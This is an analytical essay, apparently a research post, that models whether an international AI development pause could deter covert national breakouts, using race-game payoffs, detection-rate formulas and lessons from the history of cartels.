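D no longer affects when a state wants to deploy first. If π is 0.6, I is 1 and the second state gets nothing, each state will want to deploy first once V passes about 1.7, whether D is 10 or 1,000.

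If the state considered only whether deployment was worth its risks, it would wait until V was much higher, at about 8.3 when D is 10. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". At V = 5, for example, deploying first is worth −2 and coming second −4. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth zero, but each would rather deploy first than come second.

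Tan shows that this region widens as D grows, so more of the deployments that states choose leave even the winner worse off than if neither state had acted. Greater danger does not make states deploy sooner, because the lower threshold stays where it is.

Greater danger does hasten deployment if a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The state then expects a higher risk of catastrophe if its rival deploys first, and Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium". The premium equals D times the difference between the two chances of alignment. If a state puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 55%, its threshold falls from 1.7 to 0.8 when D is 10. When D is 20, it would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing.

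All this depends on the rival deploying if the state does not. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike survives. Waiting then has a payoff of zero, so the expected catastrophe no longer cancels out when the state compares acting with waiting, and the threshold for acting rises with D. Members of an agreement are in the same position as the states in a nuclear standoff, as long as everyone complies.

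Tan points out that this explains his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues. They model a choice made before the race, when each country may still hold back, while he models a race already under way. Abraham and colleagues' table contains both results. When the rival accelerates, c appears in both of the country's payoffs and cancels, as D does. When the rival holds back, c appears only in the country's payoff for accelerating, so it can deter the country from doing so.

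A member of an agreement seldom knows for certain whether the others are complying. The more it trusts them, the more the shared danger deters it from defecting. Credible reports of a covert project would weaken that deterrent, and if the member thought the hidden team was careless, its fear of the danger could become a reason to defect.

The same reasoning applies to a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects that such an accident would not by itself slow a race, because it only raises D. It could still strengthen an agreement whose members mostly trust each other. In the RAND example, doubling c from 3 to 6 would lower the trust a country needs from 80% to 40%.

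### How much danger would be enough

Gan's formulas show how large the danger would have to be to remove the temptation. His baseline puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in a joint pause, 20% in a lone breakout and 40% in a race. The figures that follow instead assume that a lone breakout is as dangerous as a race, perhaps because a hidden team skips tests that would require outside help. They are calculated with his formulas but are not his results.

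At Z = 4, an unanswered breakout is now worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from compliance. The temptation disappears, and the payoffs are ordered as in a trust dilemma. At Z = 6, however, breakout and compliance are worth the same. At Z = 16, a breakout is worth 9.4 and compliance is worth 7.9. Deterrence then requires a 31% chance of timely detection.

| Value of control (Z) | Lone-breakout risk that removes the temptation | Required detection at 20% risk | Required detection at 40% risk |
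|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 32% | None |
| 8 | 43% | 50% | 13% |
| 16 | 49% | 60% | 31% |
| Limit as Z grows | 55% | 70% | 50% |

Doubling the danger therefore lowers the monitoring requirement at every size of prize, but removes it only when the prize is small. The 55% limit comes from comparing how much control a state can expect from complying and from breaking out. A state that complies gets half of the control with a 90% chance of survival, for an expected 45% of the total. A state that breaks out gets all of the control if it survives, so breaking out is better unless the chance of catastrophe is at least 55%. For a member whose share of control under the agreement was 40% instead of half, the limit would be 64%.

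Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these figures. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed. That much danger would remove the temptation however large the prize. He also tries 25%, at which the temptation would remain even at Z = 4.

Extreme danger can also deter the leader from responding to a breakout. When Gan uses the 75% figure, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a second dangerous project, so its threat to restart is not credible, and monitoring cannot deter a country that expects no response to cheating. In his simulation, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. With the 25% figure, the leader would respond from the start, but the agreement averts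 less harm, so the members would fund less monitoring.

This matters most when governments disagree about the danger. A state that thought a breakout fairly safe could take advantage of a rival too frightened to race.

### Whether frightened governments would cheat

One reader of Plan A suggested that if there were enough political will for such a deal, neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. Another replied that fear would only lead them to set a lower limit, and that each could still gain power by exceeding it. The second reader also responded to the objection that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, saying that honour is a different reason from fear.

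Tan's model supports the second reader, even without his assumption that the rival is about to move. The best joint limit counts both states' losses in a catastrophe, while a state acting for itself counts only its own. In the earlier example, with D at 10, deployment benefits the two states jointly only when V exceeds 15. A state acting for itself would deploy once V exceeds 8.3, even if it were sure that its rival would wait. When V is between 8.3 and 15, each state therefore has a reason to break a limit that benefits them both.

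A government frightened of superintelligence might refuse to gamble on building it and still train a model slightly above the limit, if the extra risk looked small. But a series of such violations would shorten the final sprint to superintelligence, and the government could then reconsider the gamble from a better position.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a deal that is meant to be "trustless", so that each side benefits even if it expects the other to try as hard as it can to cheat. The plan therefore does not rely on fear to keep its members honest. The essay also suggests that China has a further motive for agreeing, because an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. China would still have that motive if the fear faded, but the leading country would not share it.

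Fear is also least likely to deter the member that is least afraid. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the danger, and Abraham and colleagues assume that they all assess it the same way. Suppose instead that each member has an independent 10% chance of judging a breakout safe enough to attempt. The chance that at least one member does so is then 19% with two members, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Tan draws on a similar idea, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the actor most confident in its own judgement decides for everyone.

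### If safety research succeeds

This kind of agreement is meant to allow time to make AI safe. If it works, the danger that kept its members from defecting will shrink.

In the earlier case, a lone breakout and a race each carry a 40% risk, and a joint pause carries 10%. If years of joint research halved all three risks, complying would become safer, but breaking out would become more tempting, because its risk would fall by 20 percentage points and the pause's by only 5. At a prize of Z = 4, where there was no temptation before, deterrence would now require a 34% chance of timely detection. At Z = 16, the required chance would rise from 31% to 70%. If the prize also grew from 4 to 16 over those years, an agreement that had needed no monitoring to deter cheating would come to need a 70% chance of detecting it in time.

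Gan's matched safety programme avoids this problem only because he assumes that the programme gives no help to a state that breaks out. In practice, such a state would keep what its scientists had already learned. Members could withhold some results or make them depend on shared equipment, but that would slow the safety work the programme is meant to encourage.

The members could instead raise the limit together as the danger fell. This would suit a joint project, which exists to advance the frontier. Under a mutual limit, the temptation to defect would be greatest after one government privately concluded that the next step was safe but before the others agreed.

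Growing computing power could keep a late breakout dangerous, because a race that resumed with more of it would leave less time to test each new system. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that under Plan A, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A covert project would have only the part it had hidden, but it might set off an open race that used the total. This danger would restrain the project's leaders only if they expected such a race, and years of encouraging safety results might persuade them that they could manage it.

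## What cartel theory says about cheating

Firms in a cartel face much the same temptation. They agree to sell less and charge more instead of competing, but each can then earn even more by secretly undercutting the agreed price and taking customers from the others. If enough members do this, the cartel collapses. Courts rarely enforce such agreements, so members have to make cheating unprofitable themselves. Economists have worked out when members can do this, and they can test the theory against more than a century of real cartels.

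### The critical discount factor

Suppose that the firms set their prices afresh in each period and expect to go on doing so indefinitely. A member's choice depends on three profits per period:

- D is its profit in a period when it cheats and the others do not.
- C is its profit when everyone complies.
- N is its profit once the cartel has collapsed and the firms compete normally.

Profit is also worth less the later it arrives. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit due one period from now. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 today.

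The classic account of how repetition can keep members honest comes from Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Each firm complies as long as everyone has complied so far, and once anyone cheats, they all compete from then on. A firm that always complies earns C in every period, which is worth C ÷ (1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that compliance pays at least as well if

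C ≥ δN + (1 − δ)D

Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor, the least weight that cartel members must give to future profit for secret cheating not to pay:

critical δ = (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

Suppose two equal firms sell the same product and each earns 10 at the cartel price. If one of them charges slightly less, it wins all the customers and earns almost 20. Once both compete, they cut prices until neither makes a profit. The critical discount factor is then (20 − 10) ÷ (20 − 0), or ½. The textbook chapter *16.6 Supergames* also gets ½ for its price-cutting game.

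A larger cartel needs more patient members, because each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit but can still capture the whole market by cheating. With n equal firms, the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five firms and 0.9 for ten.

The discount factor, δ, depends on the interest rate and on how long a member can cheat before the others react. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, write it as δ = e^(−rτ), where r is the interest rate and τ (tau) is that delay. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ would fall to ½ only if cheating could go unanswered for nearly seven years. A cartel of two therefore hardly needs patient members, provided that they eventually notice cheating. A cartel of ten would have to react within about a year.

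### When the winner cannot be punished

The cartel's condition has the same form as the one behind the required detection probability:

cartel: C ≥ δN + (1 − δ)D

AI agreement: C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T

The payoff from an unanswered breakout (T) replaces the profit from cheating, the payoff from an open race (R) replaces the profit from competition, and the chance of timely detection (q) replaces patience. Deterrence works differently in the two cases, however. A firm that cheats is certain to gain now and lose later, so its decision depends on how much it cares about the future. For a state, the loss is only a risk, because the breakout may succeed before rivals detect it, and the decision depends on how likely that is.

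A decisive prize forces this change. Suppose that a firm could use one period of cheating to drive its rivals out of business for good. It would earn D in every period from then on, worth D ÷ (1 − δ), which is more than C ÷ (1 − δ) however patient the firm is. The threat of a later price war means nothing to it, because nobody would be left to fight one. Only the chance that the rivals notice in time can deter it. If they do, the firm earns N in every period, so cheating is worth

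[qN + (1 − q)D] ÷ (1 − δ)

Compliance is worth C ÷ (1 − δ). The value of defecting has the same divisor, so δ cancels out of the comparison, which leaves the condition for an AI agreement.

Patience can even make a breakout more attractive. Imagine a covert project that is sure to succeed and leaves a state 1 unit a year worse off than compliance for five years, then 1 unit a year better off forever. It is worth starting only if the state's yearly discount factor is above 0.87. A government that plans for the distant future would be a dependable cartel partner, but it would also value permanent dominance more.

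*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of cartel research, gives a small example of a member escaping punishment. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave some regions to German bromine producers. Dow began selling in those regions as soon as it was clear that war had stopped the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating.

A failing firm is also hard to punish, because it may be gone before the price war starts. Levenstein and Suslow later studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. They found that members on the verge of bankruptcy were too impatient to keep a cartel going, while changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on cartels that were otherwise stable. This fits the arithmetic above, in which ordinary interest rates leave a small cartel far from its limit,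 but future profit is almost worthless to a firm that expects to exit soon.

### Secret price cuts and false alarms

Friedman's threat works only if the members find out about cheating. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that they often would not, because a firm can keep its official price and secretly give some customers a discount. He expected cartels to repeat a cycle of restricting output, cheating in secret, falling into a price war and trying again. He thought large customers would make the problem worse, since one secret discount to a big buyer could win a large part of the market.

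Edward Green and Robert Porter offered a different explanation of the same price wars in 1984. In their model, a firm cannot observe its rivals' output directly, so when the market price falls, it cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand dropped. If the members ignored every fall, cheating would carry no penalty, so they agree to respond to any large enough fall by competing for a while and then returning to the cartel. Nobody cheats in the model, because the price wars make cheating unprofitable. The members still have to fight these wars, because a member who expected no price war after a large fall would cheat.

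Poor information makes this method expensive. In a simplified version of the model, two equal firms have a discount factor of 0.9, and demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. If demand vanishes 10% of the time, price wars lasting two periods are enough to deter cheating, and the firms spend about a sixth of their time in them. If it vanishes 30% of the time, each price war has to last four periods, and the firms spend more than half of their time in them. Above 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

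Members of an AI agreement would also see misleading signals, such as an unexplained order for chips or a data centre that used more electricity than its owner had declared. Early on, they could respond as Green and Porter's firms do, by suspending the limits for a few months and then restoring them. This becomes dangerous near a decisive capability, because a few months of open racing might produce a winner and leave no agreement to restore, whereas a price war leaves firms roughly where they started. The members would then have to find out whether a suspicion was true before acting on it.

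Real cartels also prefer to investigate. Levenstein and Suslow report that successful cartels put their effort into monitoring, and that price wars are too costly to use as routine punishment. Some European cartels had their members report orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that combined the figures and sent back totals. Others sold everything through a joint sales agency, which set the price for all members, so none could offer secret discounts. Seven of the 19 industries Levenstein and Suslow studied had such an agency, and most of these seven cartels were among the more successful.

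A joint AI project resembles a joint sales agency because a shared body carries out the activity that members are forbidden to do on their own. But a firm that bypasses the agency must still find customers, who may reveal the cheating, whereas a covert AI project doesn't need customers until it is ready to use what it has built.

### Booms, slumps and an approaching threshold

The standard condition assumes the same profits in every period. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) lets demand rise and fall, and finds that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. A firm that cheats can then win unusually large sales, while the punishment comes later, when profits are back to normal.

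Suppose that two equal firms normally earn 10 each and demand triples for one period. Each can earn 30 by complying or 60 by cheating. Compliance pays at least as well if

30 + 10δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 60

so the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the boom multiplies normal profits by m, the critical factor is m ÷ (m + 1). A ninefold boom requires 0.9, and a 99-fold boom requires 0.99. The factor approaches 1 as the immediate prize dwarfs everything the firms expect to earn later.

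Large single orders have a similar effect. In the 1950s a cartel of about 40 American makers of electrical equipment set prices on 20 products. One of these was switchgear, which customers ordered often and in fairly small amounts. The firms that sold it took turns winning bids, rotating every two weeks under a formula known as "phases of the moon". Levenstein and Suslow explain that the formula would not work for turbine generators, because one order could account for a firm's sales for a year. The firms had to discuss those orders regularly instead.

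In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms protect the cartel by lowering their price during the boom, which leaves less for a cheating firm to take. With a discount factor of 0.6, a firm's future cartel profits are worth 15 today, so the agreement holds only if complying firms earn no more than 15 each during the threefold boom, half of the 30 they could have earned. The members of an AI agreement could do something similar by stopping well short of decisive capability, so that a defector would have to do more of the work in secret. But they too would give up benefits they could otherwise have shared.

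Rotemberg and Saloner assume that high demand today reveals nothing about demand tomorrow. In actual business cycles, booms and slumps tend to last for a while. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) allows for this. It finds that cheating still brings the largest gain in a boom, but that firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because a firm that expects poor profits ahead loses little by starting a price war. At the same level of demand, firms in the model therefore charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising.

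The following examples, with invented numbers, show both effects for two equal firms that normally earn 10 each.

| Profits that the firms expect from compliance | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 10 in every period | 0.50 |
| 10 now, then growing by 10% each period | 0.45 |
| 30 now, then 10 in every period | 0.75 |
| 10 now, then shrinking by a third each period | 0.75 |
| 30 now, 10 in the next period, then shrinking by a third each period | 1.00 |

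The temporary boom and the steady decline each raise the critical discount factor to 0.75. Together they raise it to 1, which no firm that discounts the future at all can meet.

When an AI agreement nears a decisive capability, the gain from cheating is large and the members have less future cooperation to lose, because their limits will no longer restrain anyone once one of them has won. The second row of the table describes an earlier stage, when the members expect the benefits of cooperation to keep growing. A rising prize can hold an agreement together at that stage, since a member that defected too early would give up the most valuable years of cooperation. The agreement could therefore look increasingly secure until shortly before a member reaches the decisive capability.

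An international AI monopoly would stay in the second row if its members were confident that they would still share the gains after the threshold. They would then expect a boom with no slump after it. But a firm's share of next year's profit depends on rivals that can still punish it, while a state's share after the threshold might depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the most capable system.

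The severity of the punishment can also change with the business cycle. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse when firms can produce only small amounts. These firms still profit in a price war, because none of them can supply the whole market, and they profit more when demand is high. As demand rises, a cheat may therefore lose less by starting a price war, even though cartel profits are also rising. In Gan's formulas, the payoff from an open race likewise grows with the prize. The threat of a race is a weaker deterrent to a potential cheat that expects to do well in it.

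Evidence from real cartels partly supports both theories of timing. Levenstein and Suslow describe Andrew Dick's study of American export cartels, which were exempt from antitrust law. These cartels were more likely to end in downturns that firms could anticipate, as Haltiwanger and Harrington would predict, while unexpected swings made no difference. But Steven Webb found that German cartels before the First World War survived recessions, and that in good times the more successful businessmen grew tired of the restrictions and tried to end them. In the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined, booms and recessions mattered surprisingly little. Only one cartel, in international steel, clearly collapsed because of a visible fall in demand.

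Levenstein and Suslow suggest that well-organised cartels learn to adjust to ordinary cycles. Surprises and very fast growth are harder for cartels to handle. Suslow found in an earlier study that unpredictable demand shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars, and George Symeonidis found that British firms were most likely to collude in markets with moderate growth. He argued that rapid growth makes the future harder to predict and attracts new competitors. AI capabilities change within months, which makes the field more like those unstable markets than the steady trade in matches and light bulbs, where cartels lasted a long time.

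### The last period

Cooperation may also fail because the members know when it will end. In the last period, the firms have no future profit to lose, so each one cheats. Since everyone can foresee this, cooperating in the second-to-last period earns no reward, and each firm cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the firms are certain of the end date and reason this way, the cartel never starts.

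An uncertain end is less destructive. Let h be the chance that the game ends after any given period. Future profit then counts only if the game continues, so the effective discount factor is

δ × (1 − h)

With δ at 0.95 and a 5% chance that the interaction ends each period, the effective discount factor is 0.90, well above the ½ that two equal firms need. With a 50% chance, it drops to 0.475 and cooperation fails. Two firms can sustain cooperation if the chance is no more than about 47% per period, compared with about 16% for five firms and 5% for ten.

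For an AI agreement, the game ends when somebody gains a decisive advantage or when nobody can enforce the limits any longer. A faster takeoff would make the game more likely to end in each period. But the members partly control how long a period is, because it depends on how quickly they detect and respond to cheating. If the 0.475 in the example is for a year and the members cut their reaction time to a month, the effective monthly factor is 0.94. The factor over the year is still 0.475, but a cheater now gains for only one month before the others respond. Reacting within a month doesn't help against a breakout that succeeds sooner, because the game is over before the others respond.

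A treaty with a fixed expiry date is prone to the last-period problem. In Gan's description of Plan A, the pause ends with a restart in 2040. A member sure of that date would have a reason to begin secret work before it, to enter the next stage with a lead, and its rivals would have a reason to begin even earlier. The parties' option to extend the pause makes the end less certain. Tying the decision to extend to safety results that nobody could predict would help more, because members could not then count backwards from an agreed date.

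States also deal with each other over trade, territory and other matters, so their relationship can continue after one agreement ends. In cartel theory, firms that sell in several markets can punish cheating in one by competing harder in the others. Similarly, a government that broke an AI treaty might expect tariffs or a loss of cooperation on other issues. These links reduce the last-period problem as long as the cheating state can still be punished, but a state with a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense could not be.

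### How long cartels last and what ends them

Many cartels last for years, which would be rare if secret cheating were as hard to prevent as Stigler feared. Levenstein and Suslow compare studies covering from 23 to more than 1,300 cartels and find average lifetimes of between 3.7 and 10 years. These averages combine many cartels that break up in less than a year with many others that last between five and ten. Some last for decades, and the De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before it first broke down.

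The 19 industries with detailed histories contained 50 separate cartels, which lasted 14 years on average. A few very long-lived cartels raised that average well above the median of six years. Levenstein and Suslow compare cartels with new firms, citing a survey which found that about 62% of firms entering American industries closed within five years. By that standard, a cartel that lasts five or six years is not especially fragile.

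Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Valerie Suslow had earlier recorded why international cartels ended. Eckbo examined two samples, and Griffin and Suslow examined one each. The table shows their results alongside those from the detailed histories.

| Source | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitute products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 43% | 26% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% |
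| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 15% |
| Detailed histories | 50 | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | Just over a third |

The first four rows combine secret cheating with open disagreement over prices and market shares, because the researchers often could not tell them apart. In the detailed histories, which do separate them, only three of the 50 cartels ended because of cheating. Bargaining problems ended about four times as many, and competition from new firms was the most common cause. Wars ended another 15%, and legal action a little over 10%.

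Cheating was not the usual cause of collapse, at least among cartels that left good records, but members may still have been tempted to cheat. Heavy investment in monitoring may deter cheating even when the temptation is strong. The samples are also far from random, because prosecutors chose some of the cartels, historians chose others, and cartels that failed immediately often left no trace. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that industries where cheating persists after a formal agreement may be unable to sustain a cartel at all.

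The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the late nineteenth century, shows how hard it can be to tell why cooperation in a cartel breaks down. It was the least stable of the cartels with detailed histories, with three episodes averaging 1.7 years. Robert Porter's 1983 study and other research show fairly conclusively that the railways switched between cooperating and competing. In the theory Porter developed with Green, a cartel uses such price wars to deter cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner cite the railways of the 1880s as an example of their theory, in which high demand sets off the price wars. Paul MacAvoy, writing in 1965, thought the railway cartels had failed simply because nobody could stop the members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow think that later economists overlooked his point when they studied the Committee to learn what makes a cartel succeed.

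Some customers came to expect the breakdowns. Brokers in Chicago stored their grain and waited until the next price war to ship it.

American sugar refiners handled suspicion differently. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001), whose work Levenstein and Suslow summarise, studied the Sugar Institute, the refiners' trade association. The refiners met every week to interpret their rules, and added new ones as members found new ways to cheat. An accused firm could dispute the facts or the rule's meaning in front of the others. Some refiners still cheated, but outside the American South the others ignored the violation or matched it with a similar price cut rather than starting a general price war.

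Many later cartels also used limited remedies. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota.

The larger statistical study, by Levenstein and Suslow, supports this. They report that about a third of their 81 cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed shares, and that these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Retaliation may have contributed to the breakups, but cartels already in trouble would also have had reason to retaliate more often. Either way, it is a bad sign when members often have to carry out their threat to retaliate.

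Members of an AI agreement would probably treat the threat of an open race as a last resort, even when it was credible. They would also need people who met often, could settle disputes over what the rules meant and could impose small penalties. Members would have to watch for threats other than cheating, too. Among the well-documented cartels, disagreement over shares ended many more than cheating did, and outsiders ended more still. For an AI agreement, the outsider might be a country that had not signed or a company that learned to train capable models with few chips.

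### How far the comparison goes

An AI agreement would probably begin with only two leading members, the most favourable number in the standard theory. Not all the evidence fits that theory, however. Levenstein and Suslow cite two American studies in which larger cartels lasted longer, and they note that trade associations usually helped to organise the large ones. An international inspectorate could help to organise a larger AI agreement in the same way, though each new member would still be another possible cheat.

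The parties to a treaty could also check on each other openly, whereas members of an illegal cartel have to hide their records from the authorities. Legal cartels show how useful openness can be. Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted ten years on average, the longest of any group in the samples. But inspection is more dangerous for governments than for companies, because it can reveal information that helps an attacker, which sugar sales figures seldom do. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten security, but he leaves this risk out of his own model.

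Most of the record concerns private firms, which want profit. Levenstein and Suslow exclude cartels run by states, such as OPEC, because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence and have means of enforcement that firms lack. Evidence that firms accept compensation for lost sales is therefore only indirect evidence that a government would accept it for lost power.

Compensation would work best for small breaches. A state that exceeded its computing allowance could give up part of the next year's, much as a citric acid producer that exceeded its quota bought from its rivals. Compensation would not help after a successful breakout, because the winner could refuse to compensate the losers and they could not force it to.

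The cartel comparison exaggerates the temptation to defect in one respect, because states have an extra reason to comply that price-fixing firms lack. A firm that cuts its price risks a price war, but a state that defects also risks losing control of an advanced AI, which could destroy both it and its rivals.

The one-time prize, by contrast, encourages cheating and is harder to offset. Most cartel members that cheated could gain some extra sales for a few months, but their rivals were still in business afterward and could respond. The low share of cartels that collapsed through cheating is therefore reassuring about an AI agreement's early years, when a violation would bring a modest and temporary lead. It is weak evidence about the final approach to a decisive capability, when the prize would be far larger than even the turbine orders of the 1950s.

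Cartels could also fail and try again. After about a decade of largely unsuccessful negotiations, Swedish brewers formed a cartel in 1894 that had better controls than its predecessors and lasted eight years. They formed another in 1906, backed by a stronger trade association, and it lasted fifty years. Levenstein and Suslow find a similar pattern of learning in several other industries. Members of an AI agreement could learn the same way from minor violations, if these came early. But if the first serious failure were a successful breakout, they might have no chance to apply what they had learned.

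## How long the others have to answer a secret advance

The other members can punish a defector only while they are still strong enough to do so. The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the last moment when they can still respond effectively. The shorter the window, the faster inspectors must find a covert project. The window's length may change during an agreement.

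Gan's model of a pause, the source of the payoffs used so far, estimates how long a leader would have to respond if a follower secretly resumed capability research. In the model, the two are six months apart and stop capability research at the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both continue safety research and plan to resume capability work after three years.

### How a follower catches up

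The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower draws near. If a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and G the gap, then

follower's progress per month = a + δG

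If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, and a and δ stay constant, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower is advancing by 16.7 units a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would close the gap in six months, but it slows down as there is less left to learn from the leader. After six months, 31 units remain and the follower is advancing by only 7.5 units a month. It needs another six months to finish, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

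Gan set the strength of diffusion to produce this result. He took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both figures are the group's judgements, and they leave the role of diffusion very uncertain. With a 12-month catch-up, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which would halve the window.

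In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its AI models improve and its computing power grows. For the full model to fit the same 12 months, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The response window ends, in this model, when the follower overtakes the frozen leader. The leader must detect the project and restart its own programme before then, so the time available for detection is

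response window = catch-up time − time needed to restart

In the basic example the leader can restart at once, which leaves a window of 12 months.

In Gan's simulation, the follower overtakes the frozen frontier but still does not finish first. The 12-month window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is enough to dominate the other side.

The model may also make the window too short, because it lets the follower secretly run its entire normal programme. A covert project would probably have far fewer chips. In the model, research output grows with the square root of computing power, so a project with a tenth of the follower's chips would do about 32% as much research of its own. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of nearly 20 months, if the project could still learn from the leader as quickly as before.

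### How much monitoring the window requires

Inspectors cannot know in advance when they will find a covert project. Gan assumes that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month while a country is cheating. If the response window lasts w months, the chance of timely detection is

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

Putting this into the condition for compliance gives the lowest monitoring rate that deters a breakout:

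m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with compliance. At Gan's original payoffs it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires a detection rate of 0.383 ÷ 12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a covert project, but they would have a 32% chance of finding one within 12 months, which is the detection probability required at these payoffs. With a six-month window, they would need twice the rate to have the same chance.

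The inspectors would need to raise their rate of findings about sixfold, to 0.19 a month, to cut an attempted breakout's chance of success from 68% to 10%.

In the model, every finding is true and both countries believe it, but real inspectors would sometimes be wrong. If they mistakenly reported a violation once every five years on average, a three-year pause would have a 45% chance of at least one false report, and each report could restart the race. More intensive monitoring might also produce more false reports, so the members could not safely rely on it alone as the time to respond shrinks.

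### What the members will pay

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff, so a country will accept the agreement only if it still does better than in an open race. Gan sets the reduction at 27 units of payoff for each unit of m. Before that reduction, each country gets 1.5 units more from complying than from racing. Neither will therefore accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

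The critical window is the shortest response window at which the parties are still willing to pay for the monitoring that deters a breakout:

critical window = ξ ÷ highest rate the members will fund

With these numbers, the minimum window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, so a pause that begins with a 12-month window is long enough. Deterrence lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

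The members' budget also limits how safe they can be. Even if they spent the whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of escaping timely detection. Reducing that chance to 10% would require each country to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The price of 27 is as much an invention as the payoffs, and it leaves out the security risks of inspection.

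### A window that shrinks during the pause

The gap in capability stays fixed as long as both countries comply, but their computing power continues to grow. A covert project that starts in the second year therefore has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but more chips to close it with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. In Rodriguez and Cox's account of Plan A, countries would cap growth at a slower pace of one doubling a year.

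The table shows how the window and the monitoring it requires change. The last column compares the cost of that monitoring with the 1.5 each country gains from cooperation.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Share of the gain spent on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 97% |
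| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 120% |

The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the burden on members would outweigh the benefits of cooperation. They would have reason to abandon the agreement even if neither had cheated and the leader's visible lead had not changed since the first day. The five-year pause in Plan A is more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

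The window shrinks more slowly than computing power grows. Over two years, the follower's computing power increases sixteenfold and its research capacity fourfold, but its catch-up time falls by only about half. Much of the follower's progress as it catches up comes from diffusion, which in the model does not depend on its chips.

If inspectors kept working at their original rate, their chance of detecting a secret breakout in time would fall from 32% at the start to 24% after one year and 17% after two. By then a breakout would be worth about 2.8 on average, compared with 2.5 for compliance. A fixed deadline for detection would also become too late. Suppose the treaty required inspectors to find any violation within a year, which would be just soon enough at the start. If the follower began to cheat in month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline,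 but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan analyses one review date at a time, with the payoffs unchanged from one to the next, and does not let the members look ahead to later reviews. Looking ahead could change whether an agreement ends at the critical window. If the members expected to renew the pause many times, the prospect of future cooperation would give each another reason to comply. But if both could calculate that support would run out at month 18.9, they would face the last-period problem known from cartels. The follower might start its covert project in month 15, while the leader was still paying for inspections but preparing to leave. Even if both conditions are met, two countries that each expect the other to race will still race.

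### A follower with more computing power

The follower in the basic example is weak. It does only as much research of its own as a country could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and keeps pace by learning a great deal from the leader. Gan also tries followers that are just as far behind and advancing just as fast when the pause begins, but that do more of the research themselves.

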